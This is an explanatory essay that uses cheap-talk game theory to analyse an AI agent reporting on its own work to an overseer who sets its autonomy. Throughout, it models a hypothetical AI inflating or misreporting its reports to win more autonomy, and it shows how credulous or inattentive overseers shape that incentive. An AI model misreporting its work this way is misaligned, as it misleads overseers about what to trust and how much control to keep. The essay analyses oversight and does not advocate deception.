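# Credulous and Inattentive Overseers in Communication Games with AI

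## What does theory predict when an AI reports to a fully rational overseer?

A communication game models a decision by a receiver who has little to go on except what a better-informed sender says. Economists have used these games for decades to study legislative debate, credit ratings, stock reports and Federal Reserve announcements, according to the survey *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017). An AI system that reports on its own work to a human overseer is in the sender's position. It often knows more about the work than the overseer does, and training does not guarantee that it aims for exactly the outcome the overseer would choose.

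Some human overseers believe whatever the report says, and others check too little. Both of these known weaknesses fall under automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, without adequate independent checking. Determining whether they make misreporting advantageous for an AI requires a comparison with a strategic overseer, one who has neither weakness, knows the AI's incentives, and correctly infers what its reports reveal.

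### The game

Suppose a company tries out an AI agent on its code for a month. The agent then sends a report m on how well its work meets the company's standard. An engineer, the overseer, reads the report and chooses a level of autonomy y, which could range from requiring approval for every change to letting the agent run the whole system unattended. The game ends after this choice. The state x is how well the work actually meets the standard, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI knows x, but before reading the report the overseer knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

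For the overseer the right amount of autonomy is y = x, so that work of quality 0.4 earns autonomy of 0.4. The AI does best at y = x + b, where b is its bias. With b = 0.1 the same AI would like 0.5. ("Like" and "want" carry no claim about an inner life here. They mean that the AI picks its reports as if it were aiming at that outcome.) Both parties lose by the square of the miss:

overseer's loss = (y − x)²

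AI's loss = (y − x − b)²

This AI wants only a fixed amount more autonomy than its work merits. If its work merits 0.2, it would much rather get 0.3 than 0.9. Its interests otherwise match the overseer's, and any information its reports convey gets through because of that overlap.

The report is cheap talk, meaning that the overseer cannot verify it and it affects either party only through the y that follows. The overseer also cannot commit in advance to a rule for answering reports, so they read the report and then do whatever looks best. This limits the overseer, because a receiver who can commit can bring about more outcomes than one who can't, as Wolitzky (2024) explains to MIT students in *Lecture 4*. Not everyone who models AI oversight accepts this restriction. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use the same pair of squared losses for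 a human and an AI and also treat the AI's permissions as the human's decision, but their human commits to the rules before the AI reports.

Theory predicts an equilibrium for such a game: a reporting habit for the AI and a way of responding for the overseer such that neither would gain by changing its own behavior while the other's stays the same. The overseer's beliefs must also match the AI's actual habit. For example, if the AI says "good" for everything above 0.3, the overseer must take "good" to mean "somewhere above 0.3". The definition doesn't specify how the two parties reach an equilibrium, or whether they do.

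### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the AI reports x exactly and the overseer sets y = m. An AI whose work merits 0.4 would get 0.4 by reporting honestly, but it wants 0.5, so it reports 0.5. It likewise adds 0.1 in every other state. A strategic overseer knows this and subtracts 0.1. The AI can respond by adding 0.2, the overseer then subtracts 0.2, and so on, until the reports cluster at the top of the scale and the overseer can no longer tell them apart.

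A shorter argument, which doesn't depend on the numbers or on how the AI phrases its reports, rules out a separating equilibrium for any bias b above zero. In a separating equilibrium, each state produces a different report, so the overseer learns the state x exactly and sets y = x. An AI in state x could then get its ideal outcome, x + b, by sending the report that belongs to state x + b. It would do so, which means the original reports were not an equilibrium.

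The claim that any bias, however small, rules out full honesty depends on x varying continuously. Wolitzky gives a version in which x can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the bias is 3/16. An AI in state 0 that reports 1/4 reduces the gap between the overseer's response and the one it wants from 3/16 to 1/16, so honesty fails there too. But if the bias is below 1/8, reporting the next grade up overshoots the AI's preferred response by more than honesty undershoots it, so full honesty is an equilibrium. If the quality of an AI's work came in a few widely spaced grades, a slight bias might therefore do no harm, though the bias would have to be smaller if the grades were closer together.

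### What survives is coarse

Thomas Schelling had observed by 1960 that talk works differently between parties with common interests and parties with opposed ones. Crawford and Sobel (1982) first analyzed the cases in between, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their central result is that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the true state.

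The AI picks whichever report leads to the action nearest x + b. If it prefers the higher of two actions when its work is mediocre, it also prefers the higher one when its work is better, so the states that lead to any given action form an interval. At the border between two neighbouring intervals, the AI is indifferent between their actions, so its ideal point, which is b above the border, lies halfway between them. The lower action cannot lie above the border, because the overseer takes it only for states below the border. The two actions are therefore at least 2b apart, and only finitely many actions fit between 0 and 1.

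If b = 0.1 and the AI has two reports, "low" and "high", the dividing line between them settles at 0.3. If the line started at 0.5, the overseer's best response to each report would be the average of the states behind it, which is 0.25 for "low" and 0.75 for "high". But an AI that observes 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would say "high", as it would for any state above 0.4. The overseer would then answer "low" with 0.2 and "high" with 0.7, and the AI would say "high" for any state above 0.35. Another round would move the line to 0.325. Each step is half the size of the last, so the line converges to 0.3.

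At that point the intervals are [0, 0.3] and [0.3, 1], and the overseer answers with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. An AI at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from either action, so it is indifferent. An AI below 0.3 prefers to report "low" and one above 0.3 prefers "high", so the overseer has no reason to respond differently. The sliding stops here, instead of running to the end of the scale as it did under full honesty, because the AI can no longer exaggerate slightly. An AI at 0.2 can only exaggerate by reporting "high", which moves the overseer from 0.15 to 0.65, far more autonomy than the AI wants.

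The general rule takes a few lines of algebra, which Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, write out for a game with a language model as the sender. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from p to q and the other from q to r. The overseer's actions are the midpoints, (p + q)/2 and (q + r)/2. The AI at q is indifferent, so its ideal point is halfway between them:

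q + b = (p + 2q + r)/4

Multiply by four and rearrange:

r − q = (q − p) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. In the example, 0.7 is 0.3 plus 0.4. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths have to add up to 1, so Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or

ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

That length must be positive, which limits the number of intervals, N. The largest possible N is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. For b = 0.1 the expression is about 1.79, so there can be at most two intervals, and for b of 0.25 or more there can be only one.

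Because the AI's bias is upwards, the overseer can believe an admission of poor work and infer the state fairly precisely from it. Intervals are wider at higher states, so praise is less informative. At b = 0.04 there are four intervals, the lowest 0.01 wide and the highest 0.49 wide. From the best report the AI can send, the overseer learns only that the work is roughly in the top half.

With a single interval, the reports carry no information. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists, even when a better one is available. The AI sends the same report in every state, or reports at random, and the overseer ignores it and sets y = 0.5. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the overseer has nothing to learn from the reports and the AI has no reason to inform an overseer who ignores them. In the example, theory therefore allows both babbling and the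 two-interval outcome. With smaller biases, it allows every number of intervals up to the maximum.

Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals because both parties would choose it before the state is known. Wolitzky reports a later argument for the same choice by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who reject an equilibrium if an AI in the lowest state would wish it could prove its state. Under babbling, such an AI wants 0.1 but gets 0.5, so it would prefer the 0 that proof would bring. The two-interval equilibrium gives it 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so it would not want to prove its state. With uniform states and squared losses, only the most informative equilibrium passes this test. That is a decent reason to use it as the benchmark, but a particular AI and overseer may not reach it, and Blume and colleagues treat the choice among equilibria as a question that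 experiments may help settle.

(The original proof that these equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, supply a correct one, and the theorem stands.)

### The AI pays for its own bias

When the state falls in an interval of length ℓ, which happens with probability ℓ, the overseer's average squared error is ℓ²/12. At b = 0.1, summing over the intervals gives the overseer an expected loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The AI's expected loss is b² higher, at about 0.041. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give the corresponding figures for four other biases, and the rows for biases of 0.10 and 0.25 follow from the same formulas.

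| Bias b | Most intervals | Overseer's loss | AI's loss | AI's loss if the overseer knew x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

The last two columns show that at b = 0.1 the AI loses four times as much as it would if the overseer knew the truth. The AI would commit to honesty before seeing x if it could. Once it has seen x, however, it always has an incentive to shade its report, and the overseer knows that. The lost information adds 0.031 to each party's loss.

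The AI also gets no extra autonomy from this on average. The overseer grants 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average quality of the work. The conflict of interest destroys information, but it does not mislead a strategic overseer on average. Even a bias of 0.01 destroys quite a lot of information. The overseer's typical miss (the square root of the loss) is then nearly 0.06, about six times the bias.

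Individual decisions can still go wrong in the AI's favour. If x is 0.35, the AI wants 0.45 and says "high", and the overseer grants 0.65, which is 0.30 too much. If the AI had said "low", the overseer would have granted 0.15, which is 0.20 too little. The AI sends the report that is worse for the overseer whenever x is between 0.3 and 0.4, which is one case in ten. As Sobel (2020) points out in *Lying and Deception in Games*, a rational receiver knows this happens but can prevent it only by ignoring the reports, which in this example would raise the overseer's loss from 0.031 to 0.083. So an overseer who sometimes grants too much autonomy after a favourable report is not necessarily gullible, since a gullible overseer would grant too much on average.

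Two of the assumptions behind these figures are optimistic. One is that the overseer knows b exactly, which is a strong assumption when the sender is an AI whose training nobody fully understands. The other is that losses are squared, so too much autonomy is no worse than too little, which is questionable for an AI with free access to a company's systems. The unravelling doesn't depend on either assumption, but both affect how reassuring the figures look.

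### Lies that deceive nobody

The results so far don't depend on how the AI words its reports. Whether it reports "between 0.3 and 1", "excellent" or "0.65", the overseer grants the same autonomy if it knows which states lead the AI to send that report. Sobel proves that if the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game are swapped one for one and the receiver adjusts, the result is another equilibrium with the same actions in the same states. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar observation about signals between parties with common interests. In his example, lanterns signalled to Paul Revere whether the British were coming by land or by sea, and one lantern could just as well have meant sea as land.

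Reports can therefore be false without misleading the overseer. Suppose the AI says "0.9" whenever x is below 0.3 and "1.0" whenever it is above. Almost every report is false, some by a wide margin. But the overseer understands "0.9" to mean "below 0.3", grants 0.15, and does as well as if the AI had said "below 0.3". Sobel describes joint work with Kartik on a version in which messages have a natural order and higher states never send lower messages. After they eliminate strategies that players have no good reason to use, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which the sender uses the very top of the scale. Senders exaggerate, but receivers allow for it, much as readers of recommendation letters do.

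Sobel's definitions separate lying from deception. A message with an accepted meaning, such as "x is at least 0.3", is a lie if the sender believes x lies outside the set it describes. This definition does not depend on the sender's intentions or the effect on the listener. It matches what misreporting means for an AI, which is that its own information contradicts the literal content of its report. An AI that is honestly mistaken about its work does not lie. A report can also be true but incomplete, as when x is 0.35 and the AI reports "at least 0.3".

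Deception concerns what the overseer ends up believing. Roughly, a report deceives if the AI had another report available that would have left the overseer's beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, report m is deceptive in state x if there is some other report n, after which the overseer still thinks x possible, such that

beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × ρ

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that rules x out. The report m dilutes what the overseer could have believed with something false. Sobel adds a separate notion, damage: a message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a better decision.

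Lying, deception and damage can occur separately in the example, provided the overseer reads any unexpected report as equivalent to one of the two usual ones. When x is 0.1 and the AI reports "0.9", it lies but neither deceives nor damages, because the only alternative would have convinced the overseer that x was above 0.3. When x is 0.35 and the AI says "at least 0.3", it tells the truth and does not deceive by Sobel's definition, but it damages the overseer, who would have made a better decision after hearing "low". An AI can also deceive without lying, for example if it lists only the tests its code passed and the overseer takes the list to be complete.

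When the overseer is strategic, an auditor cannot judge the harm done by an AI's report from its inflation, m − x. Sobel also shows that every equilibrium outcome of the Crawford–Sobel game can arise with a sender who always tells the truth, by naming the interval that contains the true state. The theory therefore predicts how much the overseer will learn, but not whether the AI will misreport. False reports and false beliefs necessarily go together only if the overseer takes reports literally, in which case, by Sobel's definitions, every lie leaves the overseer certain of something untrue.

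## What changes when some overseers take reports at face value?

A credulous overseer who reads "0.65" grants autonomy of 0.65, without asking why the AI chose that number or which other states would have led it to send the same report. This makes the relabelled reports dangerous. When the AI sends "0.9" for poor work and "1.0" for everything else, a strategic overseer comes to no harm, but a credulous one grants 0.9 to an AI whose work merits 0.1.

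That outcome is bad for the AI too, because with a bias of 0.1 it wants an action of 0.2, far below 0.9. The size of an exaggeration made no difference with a strategic overseer, but a credulous one acts on the report as stated, so the AI can overshoot. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) describes this as cheap talk turning into "costly talk", and shows that, as a result, gullible people in the audience can allow the strategic ones to learn the whole truth.

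### A fixed rule in place of a decision

An influence diagram, which maps each player's decisions, information and payoffs, shows where the change occurs. With a strategic overseer, the diagram has five nodes: the state x, the AI's report m, the overseer's action y, and a payoff for each party. An arrow runs from x to m because the AI observes the state, and another runs from m to y because the overseer reads the report. Arrows also run from x and y to both payoffs. No arrow runs directly from m to either payoff, which makes this a cheap-talk game.

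The overseer's node in that graph is a decision. We can't specify how y depends on m without knowing how the AI reports, and the AI's best way of reporting depends on how the overseer responds, so the analysis needs an equilibrium.

For a credulous overseer, the node instead holds the rule y = m, which stays fixed whatever the AI's habits are. The AI can treat this rule as part of its environment. If every overseer were credulous, the AI would be the only player, and it would report x + b and get x + b. With b = 0.1, an AI whose work merits 0.4 would report 0.5. It would have no reason to report 0.7, because it would then get 0.7, which is more than it prefers.

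Kartik and colleagues express the same point through the AI's payoff, which depends on the true state, the state that strategic receivers infer, and the message itself. In cheap talk, the message has no direct effect on the payoff. It gains one when some overseers turn messages into actions by a fixed rule, even though lying still carries no penalty. The model assumes that the AI knows this rule. Kartik and colleagues consider it reasonable to pair a sophisticated sender with naive receivers when the sender is a financial analyst or an advertiser addressing a market. For an AI, this means assuming that the system has somehow learned how people react to its reports.

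### One overseer who may be credulous

Suppose a single overseer is credulous with probability α and strategic otherwise, and the AI can't tell which. For now, assume the scale is unbounded in both directions, so the AI can always exaggerate further.

Write s(m) for the state that a strategic overseer infers from report m. A strategic overseer grants s(m) and a credulous one grants m, so the AI's expected loss is

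(1 − α)(s(m) − x − b)² + α(m − x − b)²

The AI picks the m that makes this smallest. At that point a slight change in m no longer helps, so the derivative is zero (after dividing by 2):

(1 − α)(s(m) − x − b)s′(m) + α(m − x − b) = 0

Here s′(m) is the rate at which the strategic overseer's inference rises with the report. In a separating equilibrium the strategic overseer infers the state correctly, so s(m) = x for the report the AI actually sends. Substituting this and rearranging gives

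α(m − x − b) = (1 − α)b·s′(m)

The right side is what the AI gains, at the margin, by pushing a strategic overseer up towards x + b. The left side is what it loses by pushing a credulous overseer further above x + b. Suppose the AI adds the same amount k in every state. The strategic overseer subtracts k, so s(m) = m − k and s′(m) = 1. With m = x + k the condition becomes α(k − b) = (1 − α)b, which gives k = b/α. The AI's report is therefore

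m = x + b/α

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) gives the same derivation. With squared losses, the solution is a true minimum, so the AI can't do better with a larger departure either. The result also doesn't depend on how likely each state is.

If b = 0.1, α = 0.2 and the work merits 0.4, the AI adds 0.5 and reports 0.9. A strategic overseer subtracts 0.5, learns the truth and grants 0.4, which is 0.1 less than the AI wants. A credulous overseer grants 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the AI wants and 0.5 more than the work merits. The credulous overseer's grant is four times as far from what the AI wants, but the strategic overseer is four times as likely, so if the AI raised its report slightly, it would lose as much with the credulous overseer as it gained with the strategic one.

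An AI in state x could still send the report that belongs to state x + b, which is the move that ruled out a separating equilibrium before, and a strategic overseer would still be deceived. But the same report would also raise a credulous overseer's action by b, when that action is already above the AI's ideal point.

Credulous overseers also keep the back-and-forth of exaggeration and discounting from growing without limit, as it did when every overseer was strategic. If strategic overseers subtract k, an AI that faces a credulous share α does best to add b + (1 − α)k. With α = 0.5 and b = 0.1, it adds 0.1 at first, then 0.15, then 0.175, and settles at b/α = 0.2.

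Only b of the total inflation helps the AI steer a credulous overseer. The remainder, b(1 − α)/α, is an attempt to move the strategic overseer, who subtracts it all. The AI would be better off without that part but can't credibly drop it. If it added only b, a credulous overseer would land exactly on the AI's ideal point, where a small overshoot would hurt the AI very little, while a strategic one would still be b below. The AI would then have a reason to inflate a little more.

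This also explains why inflation grows as credulous overseers become rarer. With b = 0.1, the AI adds 0.1 if the overseer is certainly credulous, 0.2 if the chance of that is one half, and 1.0 if it is one in ten. A penalty that rarely applies must be large to deter the AI from exaggerating further, and it becomes larger only when the report is already more inflated. As α approaches zero, inflation grows without limit. The size of an AI's exaggerations can therefore be a very misleading measure of its conflict of interest, because a small bias with few credulous overseers can produce the same inflation as a large bias with many.

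A direct cost of misreporting can also make wording matter to the sender. Kartik and colleagues study a sender who bears a cost c(m − x)², whether from a legal penalty or a dislike of lying, and who faces only strategic receivers. The inflation approaches b/c as the state rises, and the receivers again learn the truth. This holds for any positive cost, however small, but at zero the game reverts to cheap talk and its intervals. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, finds a similar jump when senders incur a cost for departing from a private benchmark, such as an analyst's own valuation model. Small costs can bring communication close to full revelation, but removing them brings back cheap talk.

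### Many overseers, one report

A company might publish one report on its AI agent for a thousand customers, each of whom decides how much autonomy to give it. Suppose a share α of them are credulous, and what matters to the AI is how much autonomy it gets on average. Its loss is then

((1 − α)s(m) + αm − x − b)²

Strategic customers infer x, so the AI can eliminate this loss by choosing m so that (1 − α)x + αm = x + b, which again gives m = x + b/α. Kartik and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth separating equilibrium in which reports never fall as the state rises.

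The formula is the same as for a single overseer, but the AI's situation is different. With the earlier numbers, 80 percent of customers grant 0.4 and 20 percent grant 0.9, which averages 0.5, exactly what the AI wants. This holds for any α above zero, because the AI misleads each credulous customer further when there are fewer of them. A single overseer who might be credulous grants either 0.4 or 0.9, and both are worse for the AI than 0.5. This difference determines whether misreporting to exploit credulity benefits the AI.

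The AI's reasons for inflating also differ. In the pool, it uses credulous customers to make up a shortfall in the average, so it would send the same report even if strategic customers already knew the state. With one overseer, it would add only b if a strategic overseer already knew the state.

The two models differ in whether the AI's misses cancel, and the number of people matters only if it affects this. If each customer ran a separate copy of the agent, and the AI's loss with each one were the square of its miss, too much autonomy with one customer would not make up for too little with another. The total loss would then have the single-overseer form, with α as the share of credulous customers. The pool model suits an AI that cares about an aggregate, such as total usage or a market price. The single-overseer model seems a better fit for one team overseeing one system, unless the team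 averages its members' judgements.

### Partial belief and mistaken belief

Few people believe every word of a report. Kartik and colleagues allow for partly naive receivers, who know that the sender may be exaggerating but don't work out by how much. These receivers apply a fixed rule that puts the state at or below the reported figure. Suppose such an overseer always subtracts 0.2 from the report. Repeating the derivation gives a report of x + b/α + 0.2. The AI adds back the 0.2, so the overseer's estimate is still too high by b/α, just as a fully credulous overseer's would be. The error is the same if the overseer discounts reports by a tenth or by half, provided the AI knows the rule and the scale has room for the higher report.

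So the overseer's error comes from using a fixed rule, and building moderate scepticism into the rule doesn't reduce the error unless the rule has a ceiling. If an overseer would never believe that an AI's work merits more than 0.8, whatever the report, the AI can't make up for the discount by reporting a higher value. Kartik and colleagues note that such a ceiling has the same effect as a scale with a maximum.

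An AI may inflate its reports even when no overseer is credulous. Kartik and colleagues note in a footnote that the sender only has to believe, perhaps wrongly, that the receiver might be naive. If an AI picked up the belief in training that one overseer in five takes reports literally, it would add 5b to every report, even if all its overseers were strategic. They would still learn the truth, but only if they knew what the AI believed. If the AI adds 0.5 and the overseer subtracts only 0.2 because it overestimates how much credulity the AI expects, the overseer grants 0.3 too much. To correct reports accurately, a strategic overseer therefore needs to know both b and the α in the AI's calculation.

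In Zhou (2022), *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers*, the sender can pay to make receivers more gullible, as an advertiser might by placing advertisements where people don't recognise them. On a scale with no upper limit, a fully revealing equilibrium is possible only if strategic receivers can see how gullible the audience has become. Credulous receivers limit the sender's exaggeration, but the sender, whose loss is counted separately for each receiver, would prefer to have none of them. If its spending were hidden, it would spend nothing on gullibility, report slightly higher, and get its ideal action from strategic receivers who were still subtracting the old amount. Strategic receivers can foresee this, so the fully revealing equilibrium fails.

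### When the scale has a top

In the running example, autonomy and any sensible report of it must lie between 0 and 1. The lower bound causes little trouble. Kartik and colleagues study a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper bound. They focus on the equilibrium in which an AI in the lowest state reports as it would if strategic overseers already knew the state, so it inflates its report by only b. Inflation rises towards b/α as the state increases, and strategic overseers still learn the exact state.

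The top of the scale matters more, because the AI has too little room there to exaggerate. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.5 it needs to add 0.2, so an AI that sees a state of 0.9 would have to report 1.1. Ottaviani and Squintani assume that even a credulous overseer knows the scale and treats any higher figure as 1. If credulous overseers would believe 1.1, full revelation would still be possible. They construct an equilibrium for the case where all states are equally likely. Up to a cutoff, the AI reports x + b/α and a strategic overseer learns the state exactly. Above the cutoff, the states fall into one or more intervals, as in Crawford and Sobel's game, and the reports are at or very near the top of the scale.

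The cutoff is the state at which the AI is indifferent between the two kinds of report, which is 0.76 in the example. At that state, the AI's ideal grant is 0.86. If it reports 0.96, a strategic overseer grants 0.76 and a credulous one grants 0.96. Both miss the ideal by 0.10, so the AI's loss is 0.01. If it reports 1.0, a strategic overseer knows only that the state is between 0.76 and 1 and grants 0.88, while a credulous one grants 1.0. These grants miss by 0.02 and 0.14, and the average of the squared misses is again 0.01.

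In general the pooled stretch at the top has length K times b, where K depends only on α. If α is above 1/4 there is a single interval, and indifference at the cutoff gives

α(K − 1)² + (1 − α)(K/2 − 1)² = (1 − α)/α

The larger root is the relevant one, so K is 1 when α = 1 and 2.4 when α = 0.5. When α is below 1/4, the top stretch splits into more intervals, each 4b longer than the one below it. Surprisingly, the number of intervals does not depend on the bias. There are two when α is between 1/12 and 1/4, three when it is between 1/24 and 1/12, and in general the largest number N for which α is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)).

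The table applies the formulas of Ottaviani and Squintani to a bias of 0.04. With only strategic overseers, that bias allowed four intervals, the highest 0.49 wide, and the reports revealed no state exactly. The rows with two intervals are approximate because the formula treats all the different top reports as equal to 1.

| Chance α that the overseer is credulous | Inflation below the cutoff | States fully revealed up to | Intervals above the cutoff |
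|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 2 |

The revealing range grows with α. When credulous overseers are common, a modest amount of inflation is enough to deter the AI from inflating further, so reports reach the top of the scale only when the state is high. Teaching credulous overseers to be suspicious can therefore reduce how much information reports convey. The revealing range shrinks as the bias grows. At α = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.90 for a bias of 0.04, 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.52 for 0.2. If the scale lengthens while the bias stays fixed, the pooled range stays the same length and becomes a negligible share of the scale.

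In the first row every overseer is credulous, so the AI reports x + b until that sum reaches 1 and then reports 1. The result is the same as if the AI set its own autonomy within the limits of the scale. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) derives the same contrast for people who try to influence one another's opinions across a network. The sender's preferred message is clipped at the end of the scale when the audience takes messages at face value, while the same preference produces intervals when the audience is Bayesian.

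The hybrid equilibrium exists only when the bias is small relative to α; at the very least, b/α must fall within the scale. It also requires strategic overseers to react strangely to reports that the AI never sends. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, even an AI whose work is worthless reports 0.2, so no AI reports 0.1. Ottaviani and Squintani assume that the strategic overseer would respond to a report of 0.1 with full autonomy, as though only an AI with perfect work would report so low. They choose this belief because it gives the equilibrium the best chance of holding. A real overseer who read 0.1 would surely think the work was poor, and an AI with worthless work would then prefer to report 0.1 instead of 0.2.

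The hybrid is not the only possible outcome. Ottaviani and Squintani show that every set of intervals from the fully strategic game can survive if α is small enough. The AI then has to use exactly one report for each interval, and it can use the number that a strategic overseer would grant. At b = 0.1, it says "0.15" for states below 0.3 and "0.65" for states above, and both kinds of overseer grant the number it reports. This outcome also depends on strange beliefs, because a strategic overseer has to respond to "0.7" by granting less than it would for "0.65" to stop the AI from reporting the higher number. Ottaviani and Squintani find such beliefs implausible, and Kartik and colleagues expect the standard tests for equilibria to favour full revelation where it is possible. But the model still allows the less informative outcome.

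### When some AIs are honest

The analysis so far assumes that every AI shades its reports when doing so benefits it. But an overseer may not know whether a system is honest or strategic. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, adds this second uncertainty. The sender has some probability of being honest and reporting the state exactly, and the receiver has a separate probability of being credulous. Otherwise they are strategic, and both sides know these probabilities. States and reports lie on a scale with a top and a bottom.

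Chen looks at equilibria in which a dishonest sender's reports never fall as the state rises. In these equilibria, dishonest senders exaggerate, strategic receivers discount what they hear, and messages cluster, as one would hope in a realistic model.

Surprisingly, a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, trace this to the honest senders. An example shows how it could happen, though its numbers are only illustrative and do not come from the model's equilibrium. Suppose that half of all reports of "0.9" come from honest AIs and half from dishonest ones whose work merits 0.6. The overseer's best response is 0.75. If only a tenth of the reports of "1.0" come from honest AIs, and the dishonest ones who send it have work that merits 0.7 on average, the best response is 0.73. The higher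 claim gets a lower response because a larger share of the AIs making it are dishonest. An honest AI with excellent work therefore gets less than it deserves from any overseer who is thinking carefully.

Chen also shows that as honest senders and credulous receivers both become very rare, the behavior of strategic receivers approaches the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game, which is another reason to use that equilibrium as the benchmark. Chen, Kartik and Sobel prove that any such limit passes their test on the lowest state, so babbling can't be the limit when a more informative equilibrium exists. The restriction to reports that never fall as the state rises is essential. Without it, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, any equilibrium of the original game can be a limit, including babbling.

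However, the wording does not become arbitrary again, because in the limit dishonest senders use only the top messages. At b = 0.1, they send one report for work below 0.3 and another for work above it, both at the very top of the scale. Strategic overseers can tell the two apart, but the difference is so small that a credulous overseer would hardly notice it. A rare credulous overseer therefore grants nearly full autonomy to a dishonest AI whose work merits 0.1, about 0.8 more than the AI wants.

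## Does credulity make misreporting more profitable for the AI?

Misleading an overseer does not always benefit the AI. If an AI's work merits autonomy of 0.1 and an overseer grants it nearly full autonomy, the overseer has been badly misled, but the AI has not profited, because it wanted only 0.2. "Profitable" can also mean several things. It can refer to what the AI gains from a single lie to an overseer who suspects nothing, to how an AI that everyone expects to exaggerate fares compared with one that has bound itself to honesty, or to whether the AI does better as the credulous share α rises. Some people who call misreporting profitable are thinking of the harm to overseers. The answer depends on which meaning is used, even in the simplest model.

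### A single overseer

Suppose first that both credulous and strategic overseers expect honesty and grant whatever amount the AI reports. The AI can then get its preferred amount by reporting x + b instead of x, which reduces its loss from b² to zero. With b = 0.1, the AI gains 0.01 and the overseer loses 0.01. The share α doesn't affect these amounts, because a strategic overseer who is wrongly sure of the AI's honesty behaves like a credulous one.

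In the equilibrium on an unbounded scale, the AI reports x + b/α, and strategic overseers subtract b/α from any report, even an honest one. A report that differs from x + b/α by d adds d² to the AI's expected loss, so a single honest report adds b²/α². This is 0.04 when α is 0.5 and 1.0 when α is 0.1, so the AI's incentive to exaggerate is strongest when credulous overseers are rare.

But an AI that does what is expected of it may still do badly. A strategic overseer grants x, which is b too little for the AI, and a credulous one grants x + b/α, which is too much by b/α − b. The expected losses are

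AI's loss = (1 − α)b² + α(b/α − b)² = b²(1 − α)/α

overseer's loss = α(b/α)² = b²/α

Kartik and colleagues publish the first formula. The second formula averages a credulous overseer's loss, which Ottaviani and Squintani give as b²/α², with a strategic overseer's loss, which is zero.

Now suppose the AI could commit to reporting x, and every overseer knew it. Both kinds would grant x, so the AI would lose b² and the overseer nothing. For b = 0.1, the comparison looks like this:

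| Chance α that the overseer is credulous | Inflation | AI's loss | AI's loss under committed honesty | Overseer's average loss | Loss of a credulous overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

The AI does better by inflating its report than by committing to honesty only when α exceeds 0.5. A strategic overseer grants x either way, so the comparison depends on the credulous one. That overseer grants b less than the AI wants if the AI is honest, and b/α − b more if it inflates. The two gaps are equal when b/α = 2b, which happens at α = 0.5. With fewer credulous overseers, the gap from inflation is larger.

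The threshold is one half for any loss, not only squared loss, that treats overshooting and undershooting alike and grows more steeply the larger the miss. Zhou's model has a similar condition. The sender can make a share p of receivers credulous at a cost c(p), and the fully revealing equilibrium that Zhou constructs requires (1 − p)b²/p + c(p) to be no more than b². Since c(p) is positive, p must be above one half.

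Below the threshold, the AI would do better if it could commit to honesty, but it probably can't. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant information and cannot bind themselves to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. At α = 0.1, the AI's loss is nine times what it would be under committed honesty, but a single honest report without that commitment would make the loss much larger. Misreporting can therefore be the AI's best choice each time it reports, even though it leaves the AI worse off overall than committed honesty would.

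### More credulity, less harm

The AI's loss always falls as α rises, so in this sense credulity makes misreporting more profitable. Most of the reduction comes at low values of α. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the loss by 0.05, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces it by about 0.001.

The overseer's average loss also falls as α rises. When α goes from 0.1 to 0.5, five times as many overseers are credulous, but the AI needs only a fifth as much inflation. Because loss grows with the square of the inflation, each credulous overseer loses a twenty-fifth as much, and the average loss falls to a fifth. The overseer's expected loss exceeds the AI's by exactly b² at every α, so any change in α that helps one side helps the other by the same amount.

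Other models of naivety give the opposite result. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), a model of persuasion, the sender's and receiver's expected payoffs add up to the same constant whether or not the receiver is naive, so the receiver loses whatever the sender gains from naivety. Naivety in that model means starting from wrong beliefs about the world, while here it means taking reports literally, and only literal reading gives the AI a reason to hold back.

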